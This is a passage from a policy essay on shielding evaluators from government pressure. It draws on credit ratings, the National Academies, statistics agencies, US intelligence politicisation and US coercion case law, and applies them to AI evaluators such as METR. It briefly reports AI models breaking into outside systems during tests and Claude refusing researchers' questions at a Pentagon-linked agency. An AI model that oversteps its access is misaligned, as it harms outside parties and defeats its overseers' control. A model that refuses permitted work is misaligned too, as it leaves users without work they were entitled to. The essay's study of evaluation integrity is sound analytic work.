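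In January 2022 a federal judge let the SEC pursue its disclosure and internal-controls claims against Morningstar. She dismissed the claim that it had failed to identify which version of its method it used, because a company can name a method correctly and still describe it badly. Morningstar then agreed to pay $1.15 million, according to the SEC's *Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2022). The settlement left open whether the adjustments were sound, a question the SEC had no power to decide.

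Supervisors still come close to interfering with agencies' methods. Sidley's *US SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024), a law firm's commentary, observes that SEC staff are willing to disagree with agencies about what the agencies' own methods mean. Britain kept the EU's ban on interference after leaving the union, and its financial regulator sets out detailed expectations in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026). Analysts should justify and record every departure from a method, and a separate team should validate each method at least once a year. Agencies must also report any error in a method, even if no rating changed. A supervisor who learns of every error can put considerable pressure on an agency to change its method without ordering it to.

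### Science advice that an agency may commission but not manage

Unlike a rating agency, which would exist without its regulator, a scientific committee often exists only because a government agency requested and paid for it, so the agency that wants the answer also controls the budget. US law addresses this most explicitly for the National Academies, private non-profit institutions that advise the government on science, engineering and medicine.

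The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 was meant to open outside advice to public view, but it also gives a federal official control over an ordinary advisory committee's meetings and agendas. In 1997 an appeals court applied the act to an Academy committee. The ruling would have given agencies more control over the Academy committees that advised them, and GAO's *Federal Research* records that Academy officials then asked Congress for relief.

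Congress removed Academy committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act's definition of an advisory committee, an exclusion that remains in the U.S. Code (2024), and set separate conditions for them. The *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997) bar an agency from using an Academy committee's advice if an agency or federal officer had "actual management or control" of the committee. For committees of the National Academy of Sciences, the Academy must also certify that it has substantially complied with the act's requirements, according to the *Federal Management Regulation* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations. Those requirements cover conflicts of interest, a fair balance of members, and the Academy's independent judgement in the final report.

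In practice, the agency negotiates the question, pays for the study, and decides afterwards whether to follow the advice. The Academy chooses the committee's members, and the committee drafts the report and reaches its conclusions without the agency's approval. According to the summary of current law in PolicyRisk's *Government Organization and Employees*, the committee can deliberate in private, but the Academy must publish summaries of closed meetings, the names of the principal outside reviewers, and the final report with any necessary redactions.

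The penalty is well designed because an official who takes control of a committee makes its report useless to the agency, which gives the agency a reason to stop the official. Article 23 of the EU's rating regulation, by contrast, forbids interference but attaches no consequence to it.

Officials may influence a report without "actual management or control" of the committee, though, for example by telephoning its staff every week or mentioning next year's contracts. The agency can also ask too narrow a question or stop paying. In August 2017 the Interior Department, citing a review of its grants, told the Academies to halt a study it was funding on health risks near surface coal mines in Appalachia. The committee never finished its report.

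### Early sight of statistics, and a dismissal after publication

Official statistics are harder to separate from government because the people who produce them are usually civil servants. Much of the protection therefore concerns when ministers see the figures. A minister who sees an unemployment figure a day early can prepare a flattering account of it before anyone else can respond, or press the statisticians to reword their commentary. Someone in the minister's office could also leak the figure to traders.

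Britain used to let ministers and selected officials see figures from the Office for National Statistics up to 24 hours before publication. John Pullinger, the head of the office, ended that access from July 2017. Ministers now receive the figures when everyone else does, so they have less time to prepare their public response, which is a real drawback when a figure moves markets. The change did not cover statistics from other government departments, many of which continued to give early access.

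The United States still allows some officials to see statistics early. The president's economic advisers receive the monthly jobs report the day before publication, and the rules forbid officials to comment until after its release. In June 2018, about an hour before a strong report came out, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to the employment figures. He gave no number, but traders could reasonably guess that the news was good. Such rules depend on everyone with early access keeping quiet, including the president, whom nobody else in government can discipline.

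Credit ratings have similar protections against misuse of early access and timing. Under the EU regulation, an unpublished rating counts as inside information, and the agency must keep a list of everyone who has access to it. Each December, agencies must also publish the dates on which they will rate governments the following year. The dates must be Fridays, and an agency that departs from them must explain why in detail. Fixing the dates in advance makes it harder for an agency or a government to time a downgrade around an election or a bond sale.

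None of these rules protects a statistician from government punishment after publication. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Revisions are routine because some employers answer the survey late. The commissioner does not calculate the estimates. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law allows the president to remove a commissioner earlier.

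The dismissal could not change the July report, but it probably put pressure on the people preparing later ones, who now knew that an unwelcome number could lead to a dismissal. There is some evidence that they resisted this pressure. In September the bureau published a preliminary estimate that the economy had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than previously reported, a much larger downward revision than the one that preceded the dismissal.

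But a good jobs report is now harder to believe, even if the bureau calculated it exactly as before. The government therefore benefits less from favourable figures, even when they are true. An all-clear from an evaluator under pressure is hard to believe for the same reason.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

The clearest principle from credit ratings is that officials may inspect the process but not interfere with the substance. An official could ask METR whether it applied its usual rule on cheating to Sol, who reviewed the disputed runs, and what OpenAI's staff asked it to remove, but could not order METR to report 71 hours. Such an inspection would not expose an evaluator that carefully follows a poor method. Back-testing would help less than it does with bonds, because many of the harms that AI evaluators warn about are rare, and a developer that acts on a warning may prevent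 the event that would have confirmed it. Governments would therefore need more than one evaluator. EU law already requires issuers of certain complex securities to hire at least two unconnected agencies, which rate them independently.

The National Academies' rules suggest fixing the question before the work begins. A ministry and an evaluator could agree on the question in writing and publish it, so readers can see what it leaves out. If officials later want to know something else, they can commission a second study. The Interior Department's decision suggests the ministry should also commit the money at the start, with only narrow grounds for taking it back.

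Early access to findings is harder to restrict for AI than for statistics, because a developer may need weeks to fix a weakness before an evaluator describes it in public, and security officials may have to check a report for dangerous details. The evaluator can limit the draft to people who need it for such work and log who received it, when, and what changes they asked for. A minister's office rarely needs the draft for such work, so it can wait for the final report unless the finding calls for an emergency response.

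McEntarfer's dismissal shows why the people who produce findings need protected tenure, and removals at the US government's AI testing unit raise the same concern. A fixed term gives little protection if a president or minister can end it without a reason. A stronger rule would allow removal only for stated causes, such as misconduct or serious incompetence, and let someone other than the president or minister decide whether the cause exists. This rule would also make a bad director harder to remove, and in the United States it might conflict with the president's constitutional power over executive officials. For private evaluators, who have no tenure, the equivalent is a contract that the government cannot cancel because it dislikes a finding.

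## Intelligence analysis: when repeated questions become pressure

Like government statisticians, US intelligence analysts work for the government that uses their findings, but they talk to senior officials far more often. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney made ten visits to analysts preparing reports on Iraq's weapons. Other officials kept asking about possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. No inquiry found that an official had ordered an analyst to change a conclusion, so the long dispute was about whether questions alone could have changed one. This makes the Iraq case the closest precedent for a ministry that repeatedly questions an AI evaluator.

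### The questions about Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint product. It judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, all of which proved wrong. *Analysts and Policymakers* (Wald, 2006), by a judge who had served on one of the inquiries into the intelligence, explains how thin the evidence was. Much of the biological case came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. A foreign intelligence service would not let US officers interview him. Energy Department analysts doubted the main evidence for a nuclear programme but supported the conclusion anyway, because the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict it.

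Analysts could tell which answer the administration expected even without a visit. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that before the estimate was complete, Cheney had said publicly that Iraq possessed such weapons. It adds that Congress, not the White House, had requested the estimate.

Officials pressed hardest on whether Iraq had links to al-Qaeda. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they had repeatedly been told to reread old reports in case they had missed a connection. In August 2002, staff of Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon policy official, attended an analysts' meeting, criticised the CIA for finding no link and presented evidence that they said it had ignored. Wald cites a newspaper column saying that Cheney's aides kept sending the CIA back to photographs of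 an alleged meeting in Prague between Iraqi agents and one of the September 11 hijackers. The CIA's deputy director reportedly ended these requests by saying, "I'm not going back to the well on this."

Repetition can change an answer even if every analyst is honest. Suppose no link exists and each review has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of mistakenly finding one. If officials accept the first "yes" but send back every "no", there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that they will get a "yes" within ten independent reviews. In practice, the same people reread the same files, so the reviews are not independent and the chance would be lower, but the error would still favour the answer officials wanted.

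The CIA's analysts mostly resisted the pressure. They continued to judge that Iraq's contacts with al-Qaeda did not amount to a formal relationship, and the Senate committee later found that judgement reasonable. Officials had questioned them most persistently on this subject. The analysts went badly wrong on weapons, where the evidence of outside pressure is weaker, so repeated questioning cannot fully explain the failure.

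### What the inquiries could detect

The Senate committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or press analysts into changing their judgements. Some analysts had felt pressure, but described it as pressure to be thorough. The deputy head of the CIA's terrorism analysis office said he felt pressure "to ensure we got this one right". Democrats on the committee approved the report but disputed this finding, citing the August meeting as clear evidence of politicisation. The committee postponed the question of how officials had used the intelligence.

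The Silberman-Robb commission, a bipartisan panel appointed by President Bush, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It found that the agencies did not "make or change any analytic judgments in response to political pressure" (reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, 2005), although a pervasive belief that Iraq had kept its weapons affected their analysis. Wald, who sat on the commission, acknowledges that it defined politicisation narrowly, counting officials' interventions only if they changed a judgement. The commission's mandate also excluded officials' use of the intelligence.

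The commission did find pressure inside the CIA. Managers at its weapons analysis centre rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus, and in a 2004 survey 17% of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, said that two analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability lost their positions for "causing waves", and accused the commission of burying this evidence against its own conclusion. According to Wald, analysts who wanted the CIA to admit its errors were removed only after the invasion. Their removal therefore cannot explain the 2002 estimate, but it does show that analysts could lose their positions for dissenting. She also suggests that agency heads, who deal with the most senior officials, may pass political pressure down to analysts who never meet those officials.

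In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general examined the alternative assessments on Iraq and al-Qaeda that Feith's office had written and presented to senior decision-makers. The inspector general found the work lawful and authorised but inappropriate, because the office had not made clear where it departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that his staff had been criticising intelligence, not producing it. Officials who couldn't get the answer they wanted from the CIA had obtained a version of it from his office.

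Paul Pillar, who coordinated US intelligence assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, countered in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that inquiries which asked analysts about pressure could detect only its bluntest forms. Analysts who know which answer is welcome may slant their wording without noticing, and constant requests for material on one side leave less time for the other. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argued in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and need help to sell it. He applies this explanation to the White House in 2002.

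Analysts' denials that they were pressured are good evidence against direct orders but little evidence against subtle pressure. Suppose 98% of analysts would deny pressure if there had been none, 90% would deny it if it had affected them without their noticing, and only 20% would deny it if they had been given a direct order. If an order and no pressure seemed equally likely beforehand, one denial would lower the chance of an order from 50% to 17%. The same denial would lower the chance of unnoticed pressure only from 50% to 48%. Denials from more analysts add less than they seem to, because the analysts share an employer and a professional pride in their independence.

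Comparing documents avoids that problem. In 2000 an intelligence report on Iraq's biological weapons relied on the source Curveball and warned that "we cannot confirm" production. A year later another report, based on the same source, stated that production was continuing, and the October 2002 estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had such weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the change between earlier assessments and the estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that officials' views had begun to unduly influence the agencies. That seems right, because the documents show that the wording grew firmer faster than the evidence did, but not whether officials, managers or the general expectation of war caused this.

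### Directive 203 and the ombudsman

In 2004 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the intelligence agencies, and required it to keep their analysis independent of political considerations. The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*, prohibits analysts from letting "the force of preference for a particular policy" influence a judgement. It also requires them to separate evidence from assumptions, consider plausible alternatives, and identify what would change their minds.

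The directive gives words of probability fixed meanings. "Likely" and "probably" mean 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence is separate and describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst may think an event very likely but have low confidence in the sources. The directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

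Analysts must also explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. In the Curveball case, the first rule would have required analysts to explain why their wording had become more certain when the source was the same. But the directive governs the people who write assessments, and doesn't limit how often officials may ask a question or how they may ask it.

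Analysts who suspect politicisation can go to an ombudsman at ODNI, who may counsel them, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. Analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The ombudsman works independently and holds no other post in the office, but reports to one of its deputy directors. The directive gives the ombudsman no power to restore a deleted judgement or reinstate a dismissed analyst.

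In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021) describes how this worked when he held the job. He defines politicisation more broadly than the Silberman-Robb commission did, counting attempts to change a conclusion for political reasons even if they fail. In late 2020 analysts complained about the handling of intelligence on Russian and Chinese interference in US elections. Almost all had already asked their managers for help, without success. Zulauf investigated, then told the director, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law. He had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him, but Ratcliffe sent out Zulauf's report unchanged.

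The procedure worked, but it depended on an ombudsman willing to lose his job and a director willing to let criticism of himself through. It was also slow. Zulauf's letter to the Senate committee is dated 6 January 2021, two months after the election.

### The Venezuela assessment

In February 2025, the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that writes joint assessments, concluded that Venezuela's government most likely did not control a gang called Tren de Aragua. On 15 March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members of the gang. The act allows the removal of citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so the council's finding threatened the legal basis of the policy. The finding leaked to the press on 20 March.

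*What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on press reports to reconstruct what followed. On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council to "rethink" the assessment and produce one reflecting "basic common sense" by the end of the week. On 3 April he reportedly asked for a rewrite "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. An ODNI spokesperson called the *New York Times* report on the emails "false and fabricated". The Office of Senator Warner (2025) said that the Senate Intelligence Committee, on which Warner, a Democrat, serves, had received copies of the emails.

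CSIS also considers an innocent explanation. New interviews with detained migrants had become available, and an official may reasonably ask analysts to look at new information. The FBI believed some of these accounts, but the other agencies mostly did not, because the migrants had a motive to incriminate Venezuela's government.

The council's second assessment, dated 7 April, kept the original conclusion, though Just Security describes its language as softer. The council wrote that the government "probably" had no policy of cooperating with the gang, which on the directive's scale leaves a 20–45% chance that it did. It printed the FBI's dissent, explained in half a page how analysts had weighed the sources, and listed evidence that would change its view. The standards seem to have protected the document well.

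In May 2025 Gabbard removed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* (Defense One, 2025) reports that her office presented the removals as a way to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. An ODNI fact sheet later said that she had removed former council leaders for leaking classified information. CSIS found the accusation of politicisation extremely difficult to believe. Proven misconduct would justify a dismissal, but analysts elsewhere saw two leaders removed weeks after they delivered an unwelcome finding, and heard two different reasons for it.

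Analysts seem to have drawn a lesson from the removals. *‘Little lily pads’* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites three unnamed current and former officials who say some analysts now avoid assessments at odds with the White House's views. The removals are only one possible cause. In February 2026 the CIA also retracted or revised 19 old reports, saying it was correcting bias. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, by a former senior intelligence officer writing in The Contrarian, found no bias in the three reports the CIA published and warned that analysts would learn which conclusions were acceptable.

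### Telling a probe from a signal

Kent's March email contained both kinds of question. Savage, Barnes and Haberman report that he wanted to understand how any agency had concluded that Venezuela was not directing the gang's activities in the United States. That is a fair question, which the council could answer by showing its sources and reasoning. But by demanding "common sense", he told the council what the answer should be. The April email went further and justified the rewriting on the grounds that the finding might harm two politicians. Courts would have to decide whether such a message is also unlawful.

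A probing question is about a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning, and the official can accept any answer the evidence supports. A signalling question indicates which conclusion the official wants, or mentions who would suffer from a different one. Repetition is harder to classify because each question may be polite, but a useful test is whether anything has changed since the last answer. Robert Hutchings, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council whom Wald quotes, considered it politicisation when officials returned "day after day with the same complaint" and told analysts to dig for supporting evidence. In his view, this intimidates analysts even when they resist.

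The strongest counterargument is that analysts need hard questions, and the Iraq case supports it. If an official had asked which American had interviewed Curveball, the answer might have exposed how weak the case was that Iraq had biological weapons. The Silberman-Robb commission insisted that officials should challenge analysts' assumptions, even if they do so because they dislike the conclusion. It also warned that analysts may have their own policy views. Analysts who could dismiss every awkward question as pressure would be free to let those views influence their analysis.

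A question is therefore not improper just because the official asking it dislikes the finding. Wald would let officials argue with an analyst, ask for a second opinion, or publish their own reading of the evidence as long as they label it as theirs. They should not rewrite the analyst's report or try to have the analyst transferred for disagreeing.

The same limits would suit officials who question AI evaluators. If an evaluator records each question and answer, the record will show whether an official who asks again has new evidence. Unlike the Iraq analysts, AI evaluators can rerun a test and get a different number each time, so they face the temptation to keep rerunning it until the result suits the official. An evaluator that agrees to a rerun should set the number of runs beforehand and report every result.

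## US court cases on when a government request becomes coercion

A private American evaluator that feels pressured by an official can sue, which government analysts mostly cannot. The First Amendment protects speech against the government, and a published evaluation is speech. Officials may try to persuade a speaker, even rudely, but they may not coerce one. The Supreme Court developed this rule in cases about paperback books and gun insurance and has not yet applied it to an AI evaluation.

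### From Bantam Books to Vullo

Around 1960 a Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. Its notices thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then asked the distributors what they had done in response. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Supreme Court found coercion in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). According to the syllabus of the Court's decision in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a distributor that complied had "reasonably understood" the commission to be threatening it, so its compliance was not voluntary.

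Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, did have power over the companies she spoke to. She was investigating Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, for breaking state insurance law. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she offered to take less interest in violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups (Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog, 2024). The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use that law to punish the NRA for its advocacy.

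The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out that the Court ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume that the allegations were true. The Court also let the appeals court reconsider whether Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. In July 2025 the appeals court again found her immune, so the NRA lost its damages claim against her even though it had established the rule.

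Courts usually consider four factors, none of which decides a case alone. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists them as the official's word choice and tone, whether the official had regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

### An invented letter to an evaluator

Suppose a federal agency pays an evaluator to test some models. The evaluator has tested another model at its own expense and sends the agency a draft of the report as a courtesy. The agency replies:

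> Your draft calls the safeguards "inadequate", which will cause needless alarm in the week of the release. We trust you will find a more balanced word by Friday. We look forward to discussing the renewal of your testing contract next month.

The tone is polite, but so were the Rhode Island notices. "We trust you will", followed by a deadline, reads more like an instruction than an argument. The agency has less authority over evaluators than Vullo had over the companies she regulated, because it does not regulate them, but it does decide on the contract. Justice Sotomayor wrote in *Vullo*, as the ABA Journal quotes her, that the "greater and more direct" an official's authority, the less free a person will feel to disregard a directive. An evaluator that earned most of its income from this agency would have a stronger case than one that earned a twentieth of its income from it.

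The evaluator could show that it perceived a threat by producing an email from its director saying they cannot afford to lose the renewal, and a final report that calls the safeguards "limited" rather than "inadequate". An evaluator that published "inadequate" anyway would have less evidence on this factor, so the test somewhat disadvantages those who resist.

The last sentence matters most because its position in the letter suggests, without stating, that the renewal depends on the wording. It does not help the agency that a renewal is a benefit, since Vullo allegedly offered Lloyd's a benefit too, by promising leniency.

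A court would probably let the evaluator's lawsuit proceed. If the agency had left out the last sentence, the lawsuit would be much weaker, although the evaluator would still know who decides on the renewal. If the agency had simply asked which tests justified the word "inadequate", the evaluator would have almost no case. Officials who word their requests carefully are therefore harder to sue successfully. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* also criticizes *Vullo* for leaving the boundary between persuasion and coercion unclear.

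### Murthy and the problem of tracing the effect

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided a much larger case about government pressure, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials who urged platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Court held 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

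The platforms had their own rules and had begun restricting such posts before many of the officials' messages. The users could not show that a particular official had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, or that this would probably happen again soon. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one user had shown enough. The majority did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

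An evaluator can face the same difficulty even if the pressure works. Suppose its editors normally soften 20 of every 100 draft warnings, and soften 30 after officials start calling. The calls probably account for the extra ten, but nobody can prove that they changed any particular report. The chance that they were responsible for any one softened warning is only one in three, so ordinary editing remains the more likely explanation.

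An evaluator that officials pressure directly is in a better position than the users in *Murthy*, because it can testify about why it changed a sentence. If officials pressured the developer instead, the evaluator would be in the same position as those users. For example, OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agency had urged OpenAI to block a paragraph, METR would have needed to show that OpenAI would otherwise have allowed it. That would have been difficult, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to object. Dated drafts and written reasons for each deletion would help, but the developer would hold most of them.

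### When the demand for information is itself the injury

Tracing an injury to the government is easier when it sends a formal demand, because the recipient can point to the document and the cost of answering it. In three recent cases, recipients of such demands argued that they had been injured before any court ordered them to comply.

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that advertisements on X appeared beside antisemitic posts. X sued the group, and on the same day the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating it under a state law on deceptive trade practices. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025) recounts that Paxton called the group a "radical anti-free speech organization" and sent it a civil investigative demand, an order for documents that an official can issue without a judge's approval.

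A district judge blocked the demand in April 2024. He found that it had caused Media Matters to censor itself "when making research and publication decisions", according to MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's Probe Of Media Matters*. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld his order in May 2025. Judge Henderson agreed with the result but doubted that the chilling effect alone was enough of an injury, as Courthouse News reported. She relied on harm to the group's professional work. It would therefore help an evaluator to record cancelled projects and lost sources as well as its staff's worries.

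The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Media Matters a demand in May 2025. The demand covered every analysis or study the group had conducted or commissioned on social media advertising, with "all data sets and code" needed to replicate them, according to a D.C. Circuit order (2025). A government could reasonably ask an AI evaluator for the same things to check its work. The FTC's demand was suspect because of its apparent motive. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, which takes the group's side, cites public statements by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and others about progressives who silenced conservatives. A district judge found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting and blocked it.

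In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 not to lift that order during the appeal. On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew the demand and asked the court to dismiss its appeal. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC said a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters at first indicated it would oppose dismissal, and accused the FTC of trying to avoid an adverse decision. An agency can avoid a binding precedent by withdrawing its demand, even after the recipient has spent almost a year in court.

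The Supreme Court strengthened the position of recipients of government requests two weeks later. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an anti-abortion non-profit, for information including its donors' identities. On 29 April the Court held unanimously that the subpoena had already injured First Choice, because it would deter people from associating with the group. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains that First Choice could sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to compel an answer. Lower courts still had to decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

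A non-profit evaluator that depends on donations could use the same argument if an agency asked who funds it. The argument fits less well if the agency asks only for test logs, which identify no donors. Media Matters nevertheless cited *First Choice* in its own case within days of the ruling (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). But the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, calls it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it.

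### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies and METR

The FTC is now using the same kind of demand on AI companies. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed an industry-wide investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it covered METR as well as the developers. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said demands to third-party AI organisations would follow.

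On 26 October the FTC required Anthropic executives to testify. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar orders. By early November the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

The FTC had good reason for the inquiry, since models had broken into outside systems during tests and the agency can examine whether companies misled customers about safety. But it requested marketing material together with incident records, so an evaluation that found weak safeguards could become evidence that an advertisement was deceptive. Whatever the FTC intends, a developer that expects this has a reason to want milder reports.

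The legal instrument a government chooses also adds to the pressure on a company. The Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains that the FTC uses civil investigative demands to find out whether particular conduct broke the law. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study of a whole market, without a specific enforcement purpose. Companies must answer in both cases, but a study suggests less of an accusation. A study would therefore suit a government that mainly wants to learn what evaluations have found. If the government suspects deception, a civil investigative demand is a better fit.

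METR's position is delicate because Anthropic and OpenAI had used it to analyse incidents involving their agents. According to Infobae, Ferguson said in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own. He is entitled to that opinion, but it concerns a question that METR studies, and METR may have to answer to the agency he chairs. He also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force. No public evidence suggests that the FTC is retaliating against METR or wants it to change a finding, so METR would have a much weaker case than Media Matters had.

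METR could ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if METR refused to comply, the FTC would have to ask a court to enforce it. A demand for existing logs and reports would not change METR's conclusions, but a settlement that required METR to use the FTC's definition of an autonomous attack would let the FTC direct METR's method.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also pressure a company as its customer. Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later insisted on using Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

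Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. It argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers, denied it a fair procedure, and punished it for its public statements on AI safety. The two courts considered the same events but disagreed about the last point.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
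|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Status in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

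In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin inferred the motive partly from the Pentagon's conduct. The Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit mainly asked whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that lives would be lost if a model refused to cooperate in combat. The majority read the statute as not requiring hostile intent. The Pentagon had also skipped the statute's required notice and response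 procedure, but the majority held that following it would not have changed the decision.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of a think tank close to the Trump administration. He argues that a supplier of critical technology cannot keep control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but a weaker one to restrict what other companies use in their Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited.

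On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. It remains contested whether the designation was retaliation, whether the statute covers a company with no hostile intent, and how much procedure the Pentagon owed Anthropic.

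The dispute was about terms of use, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon tried to change an evaluation. But it shows that a customer's power can extend beyond its own contract. Cancelling a contract costs the developer at most its value, while a supply-chain risk designation also affects the developer's sales to other companies. The D.C. Circuit's use of Claude's refusals matters for evaluators because many evaluations measure how often a model refuses. If officials can cite refusals as evidence of a supply-chain risk, a developer that sells to the Pentagon has a reason to discourage anyone from publishing them.

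Anthropic could afford to resist and litigate in two courts for more than eight months. A small evaluator that lost a contract after an unwelcome report might not stay in business that long, and the agency could say the reason was late work. Companies that gave in to similar pressure would not appear in any court record.

### Who falls outside these protections

The First Amendment restrains governments, so it would not stop a developer from using its own contract to block an evaluator's conclusions. Evaluators paid by the government have partial protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government generally may not end an existing contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech on matters of public concern. But an agency that commissions a report for its own use has a much stronger claim to control that report than to control one the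 evaluator publishes independently.

Government employees have the least protection. Under *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If a tester in the Commerce Department's unit writes that a model is dangerous and her director deletes the sentence, she generally has no First Amendment claim, even if the director's only reason is political. She would have to rely on civil service law, whistleblower statutes, or the unit's own rules.

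None of these rulings binds a foreign government. The EU sets its own limits on demands for information from AI developers, and in Britain the main testers are civil servants who need developers' consent for access.

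## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by consent, inside a ministry

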